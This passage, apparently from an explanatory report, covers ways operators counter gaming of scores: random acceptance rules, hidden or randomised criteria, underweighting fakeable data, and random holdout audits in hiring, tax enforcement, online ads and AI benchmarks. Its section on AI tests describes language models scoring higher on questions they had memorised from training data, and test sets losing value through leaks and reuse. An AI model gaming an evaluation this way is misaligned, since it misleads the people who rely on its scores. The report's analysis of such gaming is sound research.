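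In the example from the first section, 100 people have true scores spread evenly from 0 to 1. Those scoring 0.6 or higher are qualified, acceptance is worth 1, and faking costs 4 per unit of score. A cutoff of 0.6 therefore wrongly admits the 25 people with true scores between 0.35 and 0.6.

Now suppose the operator announces a chance of acceptance that is zero up to a score of 0.35 and rises evenly to 1 at 0.85. The chance rises by 1 over half a unit, or 2 per unit. Someone who fakes an extra 0.1 gains 0.2 in expected value and pays 0.4, so nobody fakes. But some decisions now go wrong by chance:

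- The 25 unqualified people between 0.35 and 0.6 get in with an average chance of 0.25, which makes 25 × 0.25 = 6.25 wrong acceptances.
- The 25 qualified people between 0.6 and 0.85 miss out with an average chance of 0.25, which makes another 6.25 wrong rejections.

The expected total is 12.5 mistakes, half as many as with the cutoff of 0.6. A cutoff of 0.85 produces no mistakes, but the 25 qualified people below it must fake an average of 0.125 each. Together they spend 25 × 0.125 × 4 = 12.5, the value of 12.5 acceptances.

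A steeper rise works even better, as long as it stays just under 4 per unit. If the chance rises from 0 at about 0.475 to 1 at about 0.725, half as many people face a draw.

| Rule | Expected mistakes | Spent on faking |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoff at 0.6 | 25 | 12.5, by unqualified people |
| Cutoff at 0.85 | 0 | 12.5, by qualified people |
| Chance rising from 0.35 to 0.85 | 12.5 | 0 |
| Chance rising from 0.475 to 0.725 | about 6.25 | 0 |

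An operator that cares only about accuracy will still choose the cutoff of 0.85. In *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, Braverman and Garg (2020) use a broader measure called efficiency, which is the share of correct decisions minus what qualified people spend on faking. Per 100 people, the cutoff and the gentler rise both score 87.5, while the steeper rise scores almost 94. Braverman and Garg prove that when the score is a single number, and under mild assumptions about costs, there is always a rule that achieves the highest possible efficiency and gives nobody a reason to fake.

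Sometimes the operator can't set a stricter requirement. Suppose that half of all applicants hold a certificate, that exactly these people are qualified, and that no higher certificate exists. A forged certificate costs half of what acceptance is worth. If the operator accepts only certificate holders, everyone else forges one and half of the decisions are wrong. If it also accepts half of the people without a certificate, chosen at random, forging one raises the chance of acceptance from 50% to 100%. That increase is worth only as much as the forgery costs, so applicants gain nothing by forging, and three-quarters of the decisions are right.

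Random acceptance helps little when faking is very easy. If a unit of score cost only slightly more than 0.5 to fake, the chance of acceptance could rise by no more than 0.5 across the whole range. Under the best such rule, the chance is zero at a score of 0.2 and rises to only 0.4 at a perfect score. This rule makes about 32 mistakes per 100 people, compared with 40 if everyone is rejected. Hidden text in résumés and chatbot-written cover letters are probably closer to this case than to the one in the table.

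### Keeping the promise

The operator in the example has a reason to cheat. Once everyone has submitted an honest score, it could skip the draw, accept everyone who scored 0.6 or higher, and make no mistakes. People who expect this will fake their scores again. Braverman and Garg prove that every random rule more accurate than the best fixed rule has this weakness, so such a rule works only if something forces the operator to go through with the draw.

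Competition between colleges makes the promise harder to keep. A single college has little influence on how applicants in general prepare, so its random mistakes harm it while other colleges share the benefit of more honest applications.

Braverman and Garg propose making the score itself less precise instead. Suppose the operator never sees the true score, only a test result that is off by a random amount of up to 0.25 in either direction, and accepts everyone with a result of 0.6 or more. Someone with a true score of 0.35 then has no chance of passing, someone at 0.6 has an even chance and someone at 0.85 is certain to pass. The gentler random rule gives the same chances. Here, though, the operator has no random draw to ignore, and 0.6 is the best cutoff for results that have not been gamed, so it has no reason to depart from the rule it announced. A regulator could create this arrangement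 by limiting what information operators may collect.

Noise can also make decisions fairer between groups. In the earlier example of two groups with unequal faking costs, 6 per cent of all applicants were misjudged with a cutoff of 0.85, all of them in the group that found faking harder. With the steeper random rule, neither group fakes and about 6.25 per cent of each is misjudged, so the total is nearly the same but the mistakes are shared equally. Braverman and Garg prove a similar result for two equally qualified groups with bell-shaped scores. With one fixed cutoff, the smaller group gets less accurate decisions whether its members find faking easier or harder. Enough noise removes this difference, and in some cases it also raises overall accuracy.

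### Drawing one of two rules

Most operators use many features rather than a single score. In *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, Geary and Gouk (2025) propose that the operator publish two rules and randomly choose one for each person after they submit their data.

For example, one rule might rely on a portfolio and the other on a test, with acceptance worth 1 and each costing 0.6 to fake. If only the portfolio rule is used, faking the portfolio is worthwhile. If the rule is drawn at random, faking the portfolio adds only a half chance of acceptance, worth 0.5, and faking both costs 1.2, so neither is worthwhile. Someone who already passes one rule also has no reason to fake the other, because that too would add only 0.5. When the portfolio and the test cost the same to fake, the draw makes a difference only if that cost is between 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, people fake both,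 and above 1, they wouldn't fake either even without the draw.

Geary and Gouk found the same pattern on three public datasets about house prices, credit risk and card fraud, using pairs of decision trees (rules made of yes-or-no questions). When faking was moderately hard, the best pair they found was 8 to 15 percentage points more accurate than the best single tree. The pair and the single tree did equally well when faking was very hard and equally badly when everyone could do it. Adding a third or fourth tree helped little.

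These gains are upper estimates, because the researchers picked the cost of faking at which the gap was largest. The gaming was also simulated, with subjects who all faced the same costs and an operator who knew those costs. But the researchers tried only a sample of the possible pairs, so a better pair may exist.

### Random rules for an operator that is still learning

An operator often has to find a good rule while already making decisions. Hutton and colleagues study an operator that judges subjects one at a time and tries to make few mistakes in total. They assume that the operator knows which changes each subject could make and, in the simpler version of the problem, that one rule on its list would make no mistakes.

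Unlike in Braverman and Garg's model, Hutton's operator draws a rule for each subject and announces it before the subject responds, so the subject knows exactly which rule to satisfy. The draw protects the operator against a sequence of subjects who each happen to be the hardest case for the rule that comes next, but it doesn't discourage faking.

The operator usually applies a rule drawn at random from those not yet eliminated. Occasionally the operator accepts everyone, which gives the subject no reason to fake. The operator then sees honest data and can eliminate every rule that would have judged this subject wrongly. With 1,000 possible rules and 10,000 subjects, the operator would accept everyone in about one case in 38, and would provably make at most about 520 mistakes on average. Trying the rules one at a time, and dropping each after its first mistake, could lead to 999 mistakes.

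With a million subjects, the guarantee for the random method grows to about 5,250 mistakes, while trying the rules in turn still takes at most 999. Hutton and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no random method, theirs included, can substantially beat the known minimum for non-random ones over a long enough run.

They chose to reveal the draw because, by their measure, an operator that hides it can keep making extra mistakes indefinitely. In the worked example, an operator using the gentler rule keeps making an expected 12.5 mistakes per 100 people, while one that settles on a cutoff of 0.85 makes none. But this measure counts only mistakes, so it ignores the burden on qualified people of reaching 0.85.

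### Hiding which measure will count

Examiners have long used a related method, publishing the syllabus but not the questions. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) traces the idea to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study every subject if they couldn't tell which part the test would cover. Bevan and Hood proposed something similar in the British Medical Journal in 2004 for England's National Health Service, where hospitals were gaming published performance indicators.

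The method depends on people's dislike of risk. Suppose a manager has ten hours to divide between two tasks and produces 1.2 points an hour on the first and 1 point an hour on the second. If the bonus is the average of the two scores, spending all ten hours on the first task earns 6 and an even split earns 5.5, so the manager neglects the second task. Now suppose a coin toss after the work is done decides which score sets the bonus. Spending all ten hours on the first task still earns 6 on average, but the manager gets either 12 or nothing. An even split earns either 6 or 5. A cautious manager will divide the time, but one who cares only about the average will still neglect the second task.

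The uncertainty costs the employer money, because cautious people want higher pay in return for risk. Ederer and colleagues find that the coin toss is better than a known formula when the manager strongly dislikes risk, only slightly prefers one task, and has an employer who needs both tasks done. A known formula is better when the employer can tell which task the manager finds easier, or when balanced effort matters little.

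Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, study an operator that publishes several possible rules without saying how likely each is, then privately picks one. Their example is a firm that says its interview will cover either problem-solving or the basics of algorithms. They assume applicants prepare only if they can be sure of passing whichever version is used. Applicants who are good at both topics need little preparation, while those who know only one may find the extra preparation too much.

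Wider uncertainty isn't always better for the operator, because it can discourage qualified people too, and it can waste their effort. In the worked example, the operator might use a cutoff of 0.6 but say only that it lies between 0.6 and 0.85. A cautious person prepares for 0.85, so nobody below 0.6 tries and the operator makes no mistakes. But a qualified person at 0.6 spends as much on faking as acceptance is worth, when the operator would have accepted them without it. Hikri and Rosenfeld therefore include a regulator that limits how much the operator may hide. Their model leaves out applicants who study one topic and hope for the best, which plenty of real applicants would do.

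### How secrets wear out

Secret rules are common. According to Cofone and Strandburg, the US tax authority uses an unpublished formula to pick returns for audit and doesn't tell taxpayers their scores. Credit bureaus and insurers also keep their models secret, partly to stop customers from gaming them. In the Kenyan experiment with phone data, publishing the ordinary rule made it less accurate.

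But people learn a secret rule from its results. Geary and Gouk simulated applicants who told each other whether they had got in, with one report in 20 wrong. At first, a secret single rule did at least as well as the published pair. On the card fraud data, the secret rule fell behind within 100 reports, because applicants had worked out which rule the operator was using. The pair kept its advantage, because applicants who know both rules still can't predict which one will be drawn next.

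Regularly changing a secret rule can create a different problem. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) consider people who can't see the current rule and respond to a weighted average of past ones, as students do when they look up previous years' admission scores. The operator can't assume that these people were aiming at the current rule, so it can no longer tell what their data looked like before they changed it. In the worst case, hiding the rule multiplies the operator's mistakes either by 1/(1 − *γ*), where *γ* measures how slowly people forget old rules, or by the number of different starting points from which people could arrive at the same data. At *γ* = 0.9, the first factor is ten.

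These factors apply to the hardest possible sequence of subjects for an operator that doesn't randomise, so a typical operator would lose less. They still contradict the common assumption that secrecy can only help.

Manheim (2020) points out in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* that managers may also leak a secret measure if their own results depend on it, or if the people being scored offer them something in return. In Colombia, officials did the gaming, so hiding the poverty formula only from the public would have made little difference.

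Cofone and Strandburg think operators justify secrecy by exaggerating the danger of gaming. Operators can often safely publish much of their method, such as the inputs that people can't easily change. Secrecy also hides errors that outsiders might find. If the hospital system that ranked patients by predicted cost had kept its data from researchers, the bias against Black patients might have gone unnoticed for longer.

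### Giving less weight to data that people can fake

An operator can also reduce gaming without chance or secrecy, by letting an easily faked score count for less. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, work out how much less. In their model, people inflate their scores more when the score matters more, and some are better at it than others:

observed score = natural score + *w* × gaming ability

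Here *w* is the weight that the operator puts on the observed score when it estimates the natural one. Let the natural score and gaming ability be independent, each with a variance of 1, and let the operator correct for the average amount of gaming. Its average squared error is then

(1 − *w*)² + *w*⁴

The first part is the error from giving real differences too little credit, and the second is the error from differences in gaming.

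| Weight on the score | How the operator arrives at it | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Uses data from before anyone gamed | 1.00 |
| 0.68 | Refits the rule until it stops changing | 0.32 |
| 0.59 | Picks the weight that minimises the error | 0.29 |
| 0 | Ignores the score | 1.00 |

In this example, the operator that doesn't expect gaming does no better than one that ignores the score. Refitting removes most of the error, and deliberate underweighting removes about another 9 per cent. The extra gain can be much larger, for instance when the people with the lowest natural scores are the best at gaming.

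Underweighting has the same weakness as a random draw. Once people have responded to a weight of 0.59, their data is more reliable than before, and the weight that best fits it is about 0.74. An operator that switches to the best-fitting weight each time ends up back at 0.68. Competition may force it to do this, because a bank that makes less use of credit scores than the data justifies will lose out to other banks.

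The result also assumes that the operator does not value gaming ability. A college may value skill at preparing for tests because its own courses have them, and it could then be right to give the score more weight. Overweighting can also help in Gamba and Hennesy's model of credit scores.

### Lotteries and other designs in use

Manheim compares these methods with several others that an operator might combine:

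| Design | How it discourages gaming | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Secret measure | People don't know what to aim at | They infer it from past rewards, or an insider tells them |
| Weights chosen afterwards | The operator can drop a measure that people gamed | Favouritism, and feedback that comes too late |
| Random weights | Gaming any one measure pays less on average | People may find it unfair or confusing |
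| Several measures | A trick that raises one may not raise the others | Some tricks raise them all |
| Human judgement | A person may notice what the numbers miss | Flattery, and the time it takes |
| A minimum standard | Going beyond it brings no reward | Everyone aims for exactly the minimum |

Combining randomisation with hidden rules avoids some of their weaknesses. If an operator announces that it will draw the weights at random at the end of the year, nobody can know them early and no manager can choose them to favour a friend.

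Some research funders use *partial lotteries*, in which reviewers reject weak proposals and the funder draws lots among the rest, or only among those close to the funding line. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has used one for its Explorer Grants since 2013, and the Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots when its reviewers can't separate proposals near the line. In theory, this should reduce the incentive to polish a proposal that is already good enough.

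There is little evidence that funding lotteries change how much time applicants spend on their applications. In *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (2020), Liu and colleagues surveyed people who had applied for New Zealand grants awarded by lottery. Of the 126 who replied, 63 per cent accepted the lottery for these grants, but only 40 per cent wanted it for other kinds. Most said it hadn't changed how long they spent on their application, as one would expect if applicants can't tell whether they are safely above the minimum standard for entering the draw. Only 39 per cent of those invited replied, and the survey didn't measure whether the lottery affected the quality of the funded research.

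Search engines could use chance for a different purpose, to help people find good new pages. In 2005, Sandeep Pandey and co-authors observed in *Shuffling a Stacked Deck* that ranking by popularity keeps such pages out of sight, because people mostly find pages through search and rarely look beyond the top results. They proposed moving a few little-known pages to random places higher up. In their simulations, making about 10 per cent of the results random improved quality over time, but making much more of them random reduced it. They also ran a small live test on a website of jokes and quotations, where the share of "funny" votes was about 60 per cent higher with random promotion.

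The test included no spammers, who could benefit from random promotion. If every new page has a small chance of a good position, someone who publishes 10,000 pages gets 10,000 chances. A search engine would need to limit chances per site or per owner, but spammers can register new sites cheaply.

The evidence in this section for random acceptance as a defence against gaming consists of proofs and simulations. In a field test, researchers would have to tell applicants in advance that chance will play a part and then measure whether they fake less.

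### Equal treatment, explanations and second tries

The most obvious objection to a random rule is that it treats identical people differently. Under the gentler rule in the worked example, two qualified people with a score of 0.7 each have a 70 per cent chance of getting in, so one may get in while the other doesn't. Braverman and Garg note that the law may forbid this in some settings.

Geary and Gouk reply that the realistic alternative, a raised cutoff, is also unfair. It always turns away qualified people who lack the means to fake, while a draw gives them a chance. A draw can also help an operator that must accept equal shares of two groups. *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (2024) gives a small example in which the only fixed rules that meet this condition accept everyone or no one and are wrong half the time, while a random rule is wrong three-eighths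 of the time.

This defence is strongest when the operator can't tell the applicants in the draw apart anyway, as with grant proposals of similar quality. It is weaker in the worked example, where the operator knows that someone at 0.7 is qualified but may still reject them to discourage others from faking.

Duties to explain decisions are harder to meet with secret rules than with random ones. US lenders must tell rejected applicants the main reasons, and EU data protection law entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of certain fully automated decisions. An operator with a published random rule can truthfully tell an applicant that they had a 70 per cent chance and lost the draw. That may satisfy a demand for openness, but it doesn't tell the applicant what to improve. The applicant also has to trust that the draw took place, and Geary and Gouk suggest audits or a draw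 that anyone can verify.

Repeated attempts weaken a random rule in two ways. An unqualified person with a score of 0.5 has a 30 per cent chance under the gentler rule, but with three separate tries the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.7³ = 66 per cent

Faking also becomes worthwhile again. Someone at 0.35 can fake up to 0.44 at a cost of 0.36 and use the same faked data three times. Each try has an 18 per cent chance of success, so the chance of succeeding at least once is 45 per cent, which is enough to justify the cost.

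A single operator can prevent people from reapplying until they get a favourable draw by keeping each person's first result for a year or so. This doesn't help when an applicant can go to 20 employers that each make their own draw. Braverman and Garg point out that the right probabilities then depend on the number of operators, so the operators would have to coordinate. Competing employers have little reason to do that.

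## Holdout audits

Random selection can also help an operator check whether its proxy still tracks its target, which its ordinary decisions often can't show. A *holdout* is a set of cases or data that the operator keeps out of its optimisation so it can check the target on them. A *random audit* checks the target on cases chosen at random, regardless of their score.

### What an operator can't see from its own decisions

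Suppose an employer gets 1,000 applications and hires the 200 people its scoring software ranks highest. A year later, 140 of them, or 70 per cent, are doing well. If 70 per cent of the 800 rejected applicants would also have done well, the software was no better than choosing at random, but if only 20 per cent would have, it is excellent. The employer can't tell which is true, because nobody it rejected ever did the job. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem.

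Comparing the 200 hires with each other isn't enough to tell whether the scores predict job performance. If they all scored between 90 and 100, their scores may barely predict who does best, even if people who score 95 do the job far better than people who score 40.

If the success rate later falls to 60 per cent, applicants may have learned to raise their scores, or the job may have become harder for everyone. To find out which, the employer needs to know how people with lower scores would have done.

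Refitting the software on its own hires can make the problem permanent. If three people from one college did badly years ago and the software has rejected that college's graduates ever since, there will be no new hires from the college whose performance could correct it.

### Letting some applicants past the filter

The simplest remedy is to let a few applicants through at random. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) studied a more targeted version, using 88,666 applications to a large US company for jobs in business and data analysis. Recruiters rejected 95 per cent of applicants based on their files, and only one interview in ten led to a hire.

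The researchers built two models that choose whom to interview. One predicts each applicant's chance of being hired after an interview and picks the highest. The other adds a bonus for applicants unlike those it has learned from:

score = predicted chance of a hire + 1.96 × unfamiliarity

Suppose applicant A has a predicted chance of 12 per cent and an unfamiliarity of 2 points, while applicant B has 10 per cent and 5 points. The first model ranks A higher. The second model adds a bonus for unfamiliarity, which brings the scores to 15.9 for A and 19.8 for B. It selects B for an interview because the result would provide more information. The bonus shrinks as the model gets data on more applicants like B.

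The researchers first trained both models on applications from 2016 and 2017. They then ran the models on the applications from January 2018 to April 2019, updating them after every 100 applicants.

| | Company's recruiters | Prediction only | Prediction plus bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic share of those chosen | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Share hired after an interview | 10% | 32% (estimated) | 27% (estimated) |

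The second model had no explicit instruction to increase diversity. When the researchers removed race, ethnicity and gender from its inputs, the Black and Hispanic share fell to 14 per cent, which was still above the recruiters' figure.

The two estimates in the last row have the same missing-data problem as the employer in the example, because many of the applicants the models chose were never interviewed. Li and colleagues filled the gap with the results of similar applicants who were interviewed, giving more weight to the kinds of people recruiters seldom chose. This works only if recruiters didn't base their choices on information missing from the data.

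The company had accidentally run an experiment by assigning applications to recruiters at random. A recruiter at the 75th percentile of leniency passed 50 per cent more applicants than one at the 25th, so some people got an interview only because of who read their application. This is close to letting applicants through the filter at random. If strict recruiters had been weeding out weak applicants, the people they passed should have done better in interviews than those passed by lenient recruiters, but they did no better. Among the borderline applicants, whose interviews depended on which recruiter they got, those the models scored highly were more likely to get the job.

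The bonus also helped when the applicants changed. In a simulation, the researchers made Black applicants steadily stronger during 2018. The model with the bonus detected the improvement much sooner than the model without it, which rarely picked Black applicants and so had little data that would show they had improved.

The company never used either model. The researchers could update them only with data on applicants whom the model chose and the company had interviewed. They also defined success as getting hired, which depends on the company's own judgement and may be biased. Of nearly 49,000 applicants in the earlier period, only 296 had a job rating. The small group with such data provides only weak evidence that the models' scores tended to rise with performance and the recruiters' preferences did not.

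A bonus for unfamiliar files could itself become a proxy to game, since applicants who learned of it could add an odd qualification or two. Choosing interviewees purely at random prevents this, but it wastes more interviews on people with little chance of being hired.

### How many cases an audit needs

Return to the employer whose hires succeed 70 per cent of the time. It now hires some rejected applicants at random and wants to know whether they do worse. The usual standard allows a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when there is no difference and asks for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

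*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates, 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent and 0.84 from the 80 per cent. For rates of 70 and 60 per cent,

*n* = 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.24) / 0.01 ≈ 350

| Success rates to tell apart | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 70% and 50% | 90 |
| 70% and 60% | 350 |
| 70% and 65% | 1,370 |
| 70% and 68% | 8,400 |

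Halving the difference an audit needs to detect roughly quadruples the number of people it requires, so an audit can detect that a filter has stopped working with far fewer people than it needs to detect that one is slightly worse than last year. Even with 350 people in each group, one audit in five would miss a real difference of ten percentage points.

An operator with plenty of accepted cases needs fewer random ones. If the employer already had records of many thousands of hires, about 190 randomly admitted people would be enough to distinguish a rate of 60 per cent from one of 70. That is still far more than a firm that hires 20 people a year could admit, though a company that sells screening software could pool results from many clients.

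An interview costs less than a hire, but an audit still needs many interviews. At the company that Li and colleagues studied, it would take about 430 interviews in each group to detect a difference between a 5 per cent hire rate for randomly chosen applicants and a 10 per cent rate for the others. The company held 2,275 interviews during the 16-month test, so nearly a fifth would have gone to randomly chosen applicants.

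### Keeping users on one version for months

Google can record within seconds whether a user clicks on an advert, but a short experiment can't show how that user will behave months later, after getting used to more adverts or worse ones. The company's researchers use *ads blindness* to mean learning to ignore adverts, and *sightedness* to mean a growing willingness to click on them.

A short test can mislead, as this example with invented numbers shows. An extra advert on each page raises revenue by 20 per cent on the first day, but users gradually come to click 25 per cent less. Revenue ends up 10 per cent below its old level (1.2 × 0.75 = 0.9). If users adjust along a typical learning curve with a time constant of 60 days, revenue is still up by 14 per cent after two weeks. It doesn't drop below its old level until day 66, long after most tests would have ended.

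Running the test for longer only partly solves the problem. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explain that the immediate effect of a change is usually much larger than the effect of learning, and drifts with the season and with other updates to the site. A small shift in the immediate effect can completely hide the effect of learning. They tried to correct for this with statistical models and found it basically impossible.

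One group of users saw a new version for months while another saw the old one. Then both groups saw the same version, so any remaining difference in how they clicked had to come from what they had seen earlier.

That method produces no result until the end, so the researchers added a daily comparison. Each day they showed the new version to a fresh random sample of people who had almost always seen the old one, and compared them with users who had seen the new version all along. Both groups saw the same pages that day and differed only in which version they had seen before, so the researchers could track the learning as it happened.

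Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, tracked ten changes to the number and ranking of adverts this way. In each group, users' willingness to click settled at a new level. Whether it rose or fell depended on the quality of the adverts they had seen or clicked before. Hohnhold and O'Brien describe quality as a combination of how relevant the advert was and how good its linked page was.

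Google acted on the results. In 2011 it changed the auction that ranks adverts to give more weight to users' satisfaction after a click. It also cut the number of adverts on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for both users and the business. If Google had relied on the short-term proxy, revenue during the test, it would have had reason to keep those adverts.

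The finding may not carry over to every platform. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) had 1,810 Facebook users install a browser extension, which hid 82 per cent of adverts for some of them. This raised their time on the site by only 6 per cent, so people seem to tolerate a lot of advertising there. But when the extension replaced targeted adverts with untargeted ones, clicks and long-run engagement fell, which fits Google's conclusion that quality matters.

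Platforms can also withhold every change from one group of users. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Collis) describes such a group at Facebook, which runs thousands of tests and uses the group to measure their combined effect over time. A hundred changes that each look harmless in a two-week test may together produce a feed that people like less.

### Auditing tax returns by chance

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can't examine every tax return, so it scores them. Its long-standing formula, DIF, estimates how likely an examination is to change the tax owed. The score is a proxy for the target, which is whether a return is wrong.

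The agency often judges how well it selects returns by the *no-change rate*, the share of examinations that find nothing to correct. A low rate shows that the flagged returns deserved attention, but it gives no information about errors in unflagged returns.

The National Research Program supplies that information by examining returns that the IRS picks at random. The agency first sorts returns into groups, for instance by income and self-employment, then draws from each group. According to *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by GAO, which reviews federal agencies for Congress, the IRS uses the results mainly to estimate how much tax goes unpaid and how much it wrongly pays out, and to update the models that choose ordinary examinations.

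Random examinations find underreported income that a score based on people's own figures would miss. GAO estimated that 37 per cent of taxpayers who reported a loss or no income in 2014 and 2015 moved into a higher income bracket after an examination, sometimes a much higher one. About 65 per cent of people with income from their own unincorporated business had reported too little, by an average of $13,500.

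The IRS and its Treasury watchdog, TIGTA, have a running dispute about whether ordinary examinations could do the same job. In *Improvements in Return Scoring and Resource Allocation* (2019), TIGTA argued that the IRS should use results from these examinations to improve the DIF score. The IRS disagreed and pointed to its data from random audits. It had good reason, because ordinary examinations mostly cover returns that the score already rates as suspicious. Refitting the score on those alone would repeat the employer's mistake of learning only from its own hires.

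But the random data have become scarce. The programme examined about 45,000 returns for the tax year 2001, around 14,000 a year in the early 2010s, and 4,000 for 2021. Only 1,500 of the 2021 returns came from a random draw that could select any return. The programme used models to pick the other 2,500 as likely to yield a large correction, so they resemble ordinary examinations.

Smaller samples reduce precision most for small groups. The old samples included more than 2,500 claims for a tax credit for low earners, and the new ones include fewer than 500. For an error rate near 50 per cent, this raises the margin of error from about 2 percentage points to more than 4. The IRS is looking for ways to combine results from random and ordinary audits, which makes sense if it corrects for how it selected the ordinary ones.

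The IRS's newest selection models don't learn from either. TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025) describes models that learn how the lines of a tax return usually relate to each other and pick out returns that don't fit. An unusual return isn't necessarily wrong, so unusualness is another proxy. TIGTA found that the IRS had no process for checking whether these models did better than the methods they replaced. The IRS agreed to set one up if staffing allowed.

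### Test questions that no model has seen

A company that trains an AI model can't easily rule out that the training data included the questions in a public test. A model that has memorised the answers scores well even if it lacks the skill the test is meant to measure.

In 2024, researchers had people write GSM1k, a private set of problems similar in style and difficulty to GSM8k, a popular public collection of school arithmetic problems. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) reports that some models did up to 8 per cent worse on the new problems. Models that were better at reproducing the old problems word for word tended to drop further, which suggests that their training data had included those problems. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop, and even the models with the largest drops could solve many of the new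 problems.

Memorisation had inflated some scores on school arithmetic tests, but it did not explain most of the models' ability. The result is now dated, because school arithmetic stopped being a useful test of leading models long ago.

Later tests have tried two ways of keeping questions unseen. One is to use questions written after the model was trained. MathArena, which Mislav Balunović and colleagues introduced in 2025, tests models on mathematics competitions soon after they take place. The researchers found strong signs that models had already seen the problems from one well-known 2024 competition. New questions don't have to be kept secret, but later models may have trained on them, so each test needs a new set. If one year's problems are harder, the lower scores can look like a decline in ability.

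Organisers can also keep the test questions secret. The ARC Prize, a visual puzzle competition, has one set of puzzles that anyone can study and another that entrants never see. The organisers run each program on the hidden puzzles without an internet connection, so the program can't send the puzzles to anyone. They use a separate hidden set for commercial models, because those run on the company's own computers and so the company receives the puzzles.

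Secrecy also depends on who pays for the test. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, and received most of the problems and solutions. Epoch withheld some, so it can compare a model's results on the problems OpenAI had with its results on those OpenAI didn't have. If the two sets are equally hard, a much higher score on the problems OpenAI had would suggest that access had inflated the result.

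### How a holdout wears out

A holdout can lose its value even if nobody leaks it. If a company tests many versions on it and reports the best result, that result is partly due to luck, as with private tests on Arena. If 50 versions of a hiring program each have a true accuracy of 60 per cent and make unrelated mistakes, the best will score about 66 per cent on a holdout of 350 workers.

A holdout becomes less reliable when each test shapes the next version of a program. Cynthia Dwork and co-authors demonstrated this in *The reusable holdout* (*Science*, 2015). They generated 10,000 variables unrelated to the outcome, so no program could do better than 50 per cent. Their simulated analyst kept the variables whose correlation with the outcome had the same sign in both the training data and the holdout, then built a program from the 500 with the strongest correlations. The program was right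 about 63 per cent of the time on the holdout, but only 50 per cent of the time on new data.

Their remedy is to put a small program between the analyst and the holdout. For each question, it works as follows:

1. It calculates the answer on the training data and on the holdout.
2. If the two are close, it returns the training answer. The analyst learns only that they agree.
3. If they differ by more than a threshold, which it varies slightly at random, it returns the holdout answer with some random noise added, and deducts one from a budget.
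4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering and the operator needs new data.

If the threshold is 4 points and a version gets 74 per cent right on the training data and 73 on the holdout, the analyst sees 74. If it gets 74 and 61, the analyst might see 62, which is accurate enough to show that the version is no good but too imprecise to tune against. In the same experiment, this method correctly showed that the analyst's program was no better than a coin toss.

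The method uses most of its budget on queries where overfitting has made the training and holdout answers differ, so it can answer a huge number of queries if few of them reveal such a gap. It needs a fairly large holdout, because on a small one the noise would obscure the answers. It also can't help if a model has already trained on the holdout questions, since the training and holdout answers would then agree.

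Reusing a test set may do less harm in practice than in this experiment. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a collection of photographs that researchers had used for years to compare image-recognition programs. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photographs, but the programs ranked in nearly the same order, and the gaps between them widened. If the best programs had owed their scores to luck from years of reuse, their lead should have shrunk. Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy fell probably because the new photographs were slightly harder.

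### When the audit goes wrong

An audit can check the target only through something measurable, so it often checks one proxy against another. A manager's rating of a new employee, for example, may depend on how well the two get on. Even a tax examination doesn't establish what someone owes. Examiners detected about $145 billion a year in unpaid individual income tax for 2014 to 2016. The IRS estimates that the true figure was $278 billion, after adjusting for the fact that some examiners find more than others on similar returns. The adjustment estimates what the best examiner would have found, so it leaves out anything that all examiners miss. In a trial on returns with incomes above $30 million, specialists in wealthy taxpayers generally flagged different problems from the examiners who do the IRS's random examinations.

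People may also behave differently if they know they are being audited. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed US emissions tests for years because their software detected the test and reduced emissions only then. Tax examinations avoid this problem because people don't learn that the IRS has picked them until after they have filed. An employer that hires some people at random should keep their managers from knowing who was hired this way, or the managers may assume those people will fail.

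Some outcomes arrive too late to be of much use. The IRS didn't publish its estimates for 2014 to 2016 until October 2022. It then projected the figures for 2021 by assuming that people's behaviour hadn't changed, so a tax dodge that spread in 2018 would not appear in the projection.

The harm an audit does depends on what happens when the operator accepts someone who fails. Suppose a lender grants $10,000 loans to 350 applicants it would normally reject. If 30 per cent default instead of the usual 5, and the lender loses half of each bad loan, the audit costs it about $440,000 more than ordinary lending. It also leaves 105 borrowers with a default on their record, and they may not have known they were part of an experiment. A parole board could hardly justify releasing prisoners at random to measure reoffending.

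Random audits burden people who have done nothing wrong. KPBS's *Random Tax Audits Return to the IRS* (2007) reported that the IRS was selecting 13,000 taxpayers it had no reason to suspect, and that many of them faced a more thorough examination than usual. Each random audit also takes an examiner away from a suspicious return. That matters more now because the agency has lost thousands of staff and its audits brought in $3.5 billion less in fiscal 2025, according to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*.

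An operator can reduce the losses from a holdout audit by giving applicants just below the cutoff a better chance of admission than those far below it, then correcting for the unequal chances in the analysis. It will still have little evidence about applicants with the lowest scores. An operator that can't admit applicants at random can look for chance variation in its existing decisions, such as whether an applicant happened to get a lenient or a strict recruiter.

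### Which gaming an audit catches

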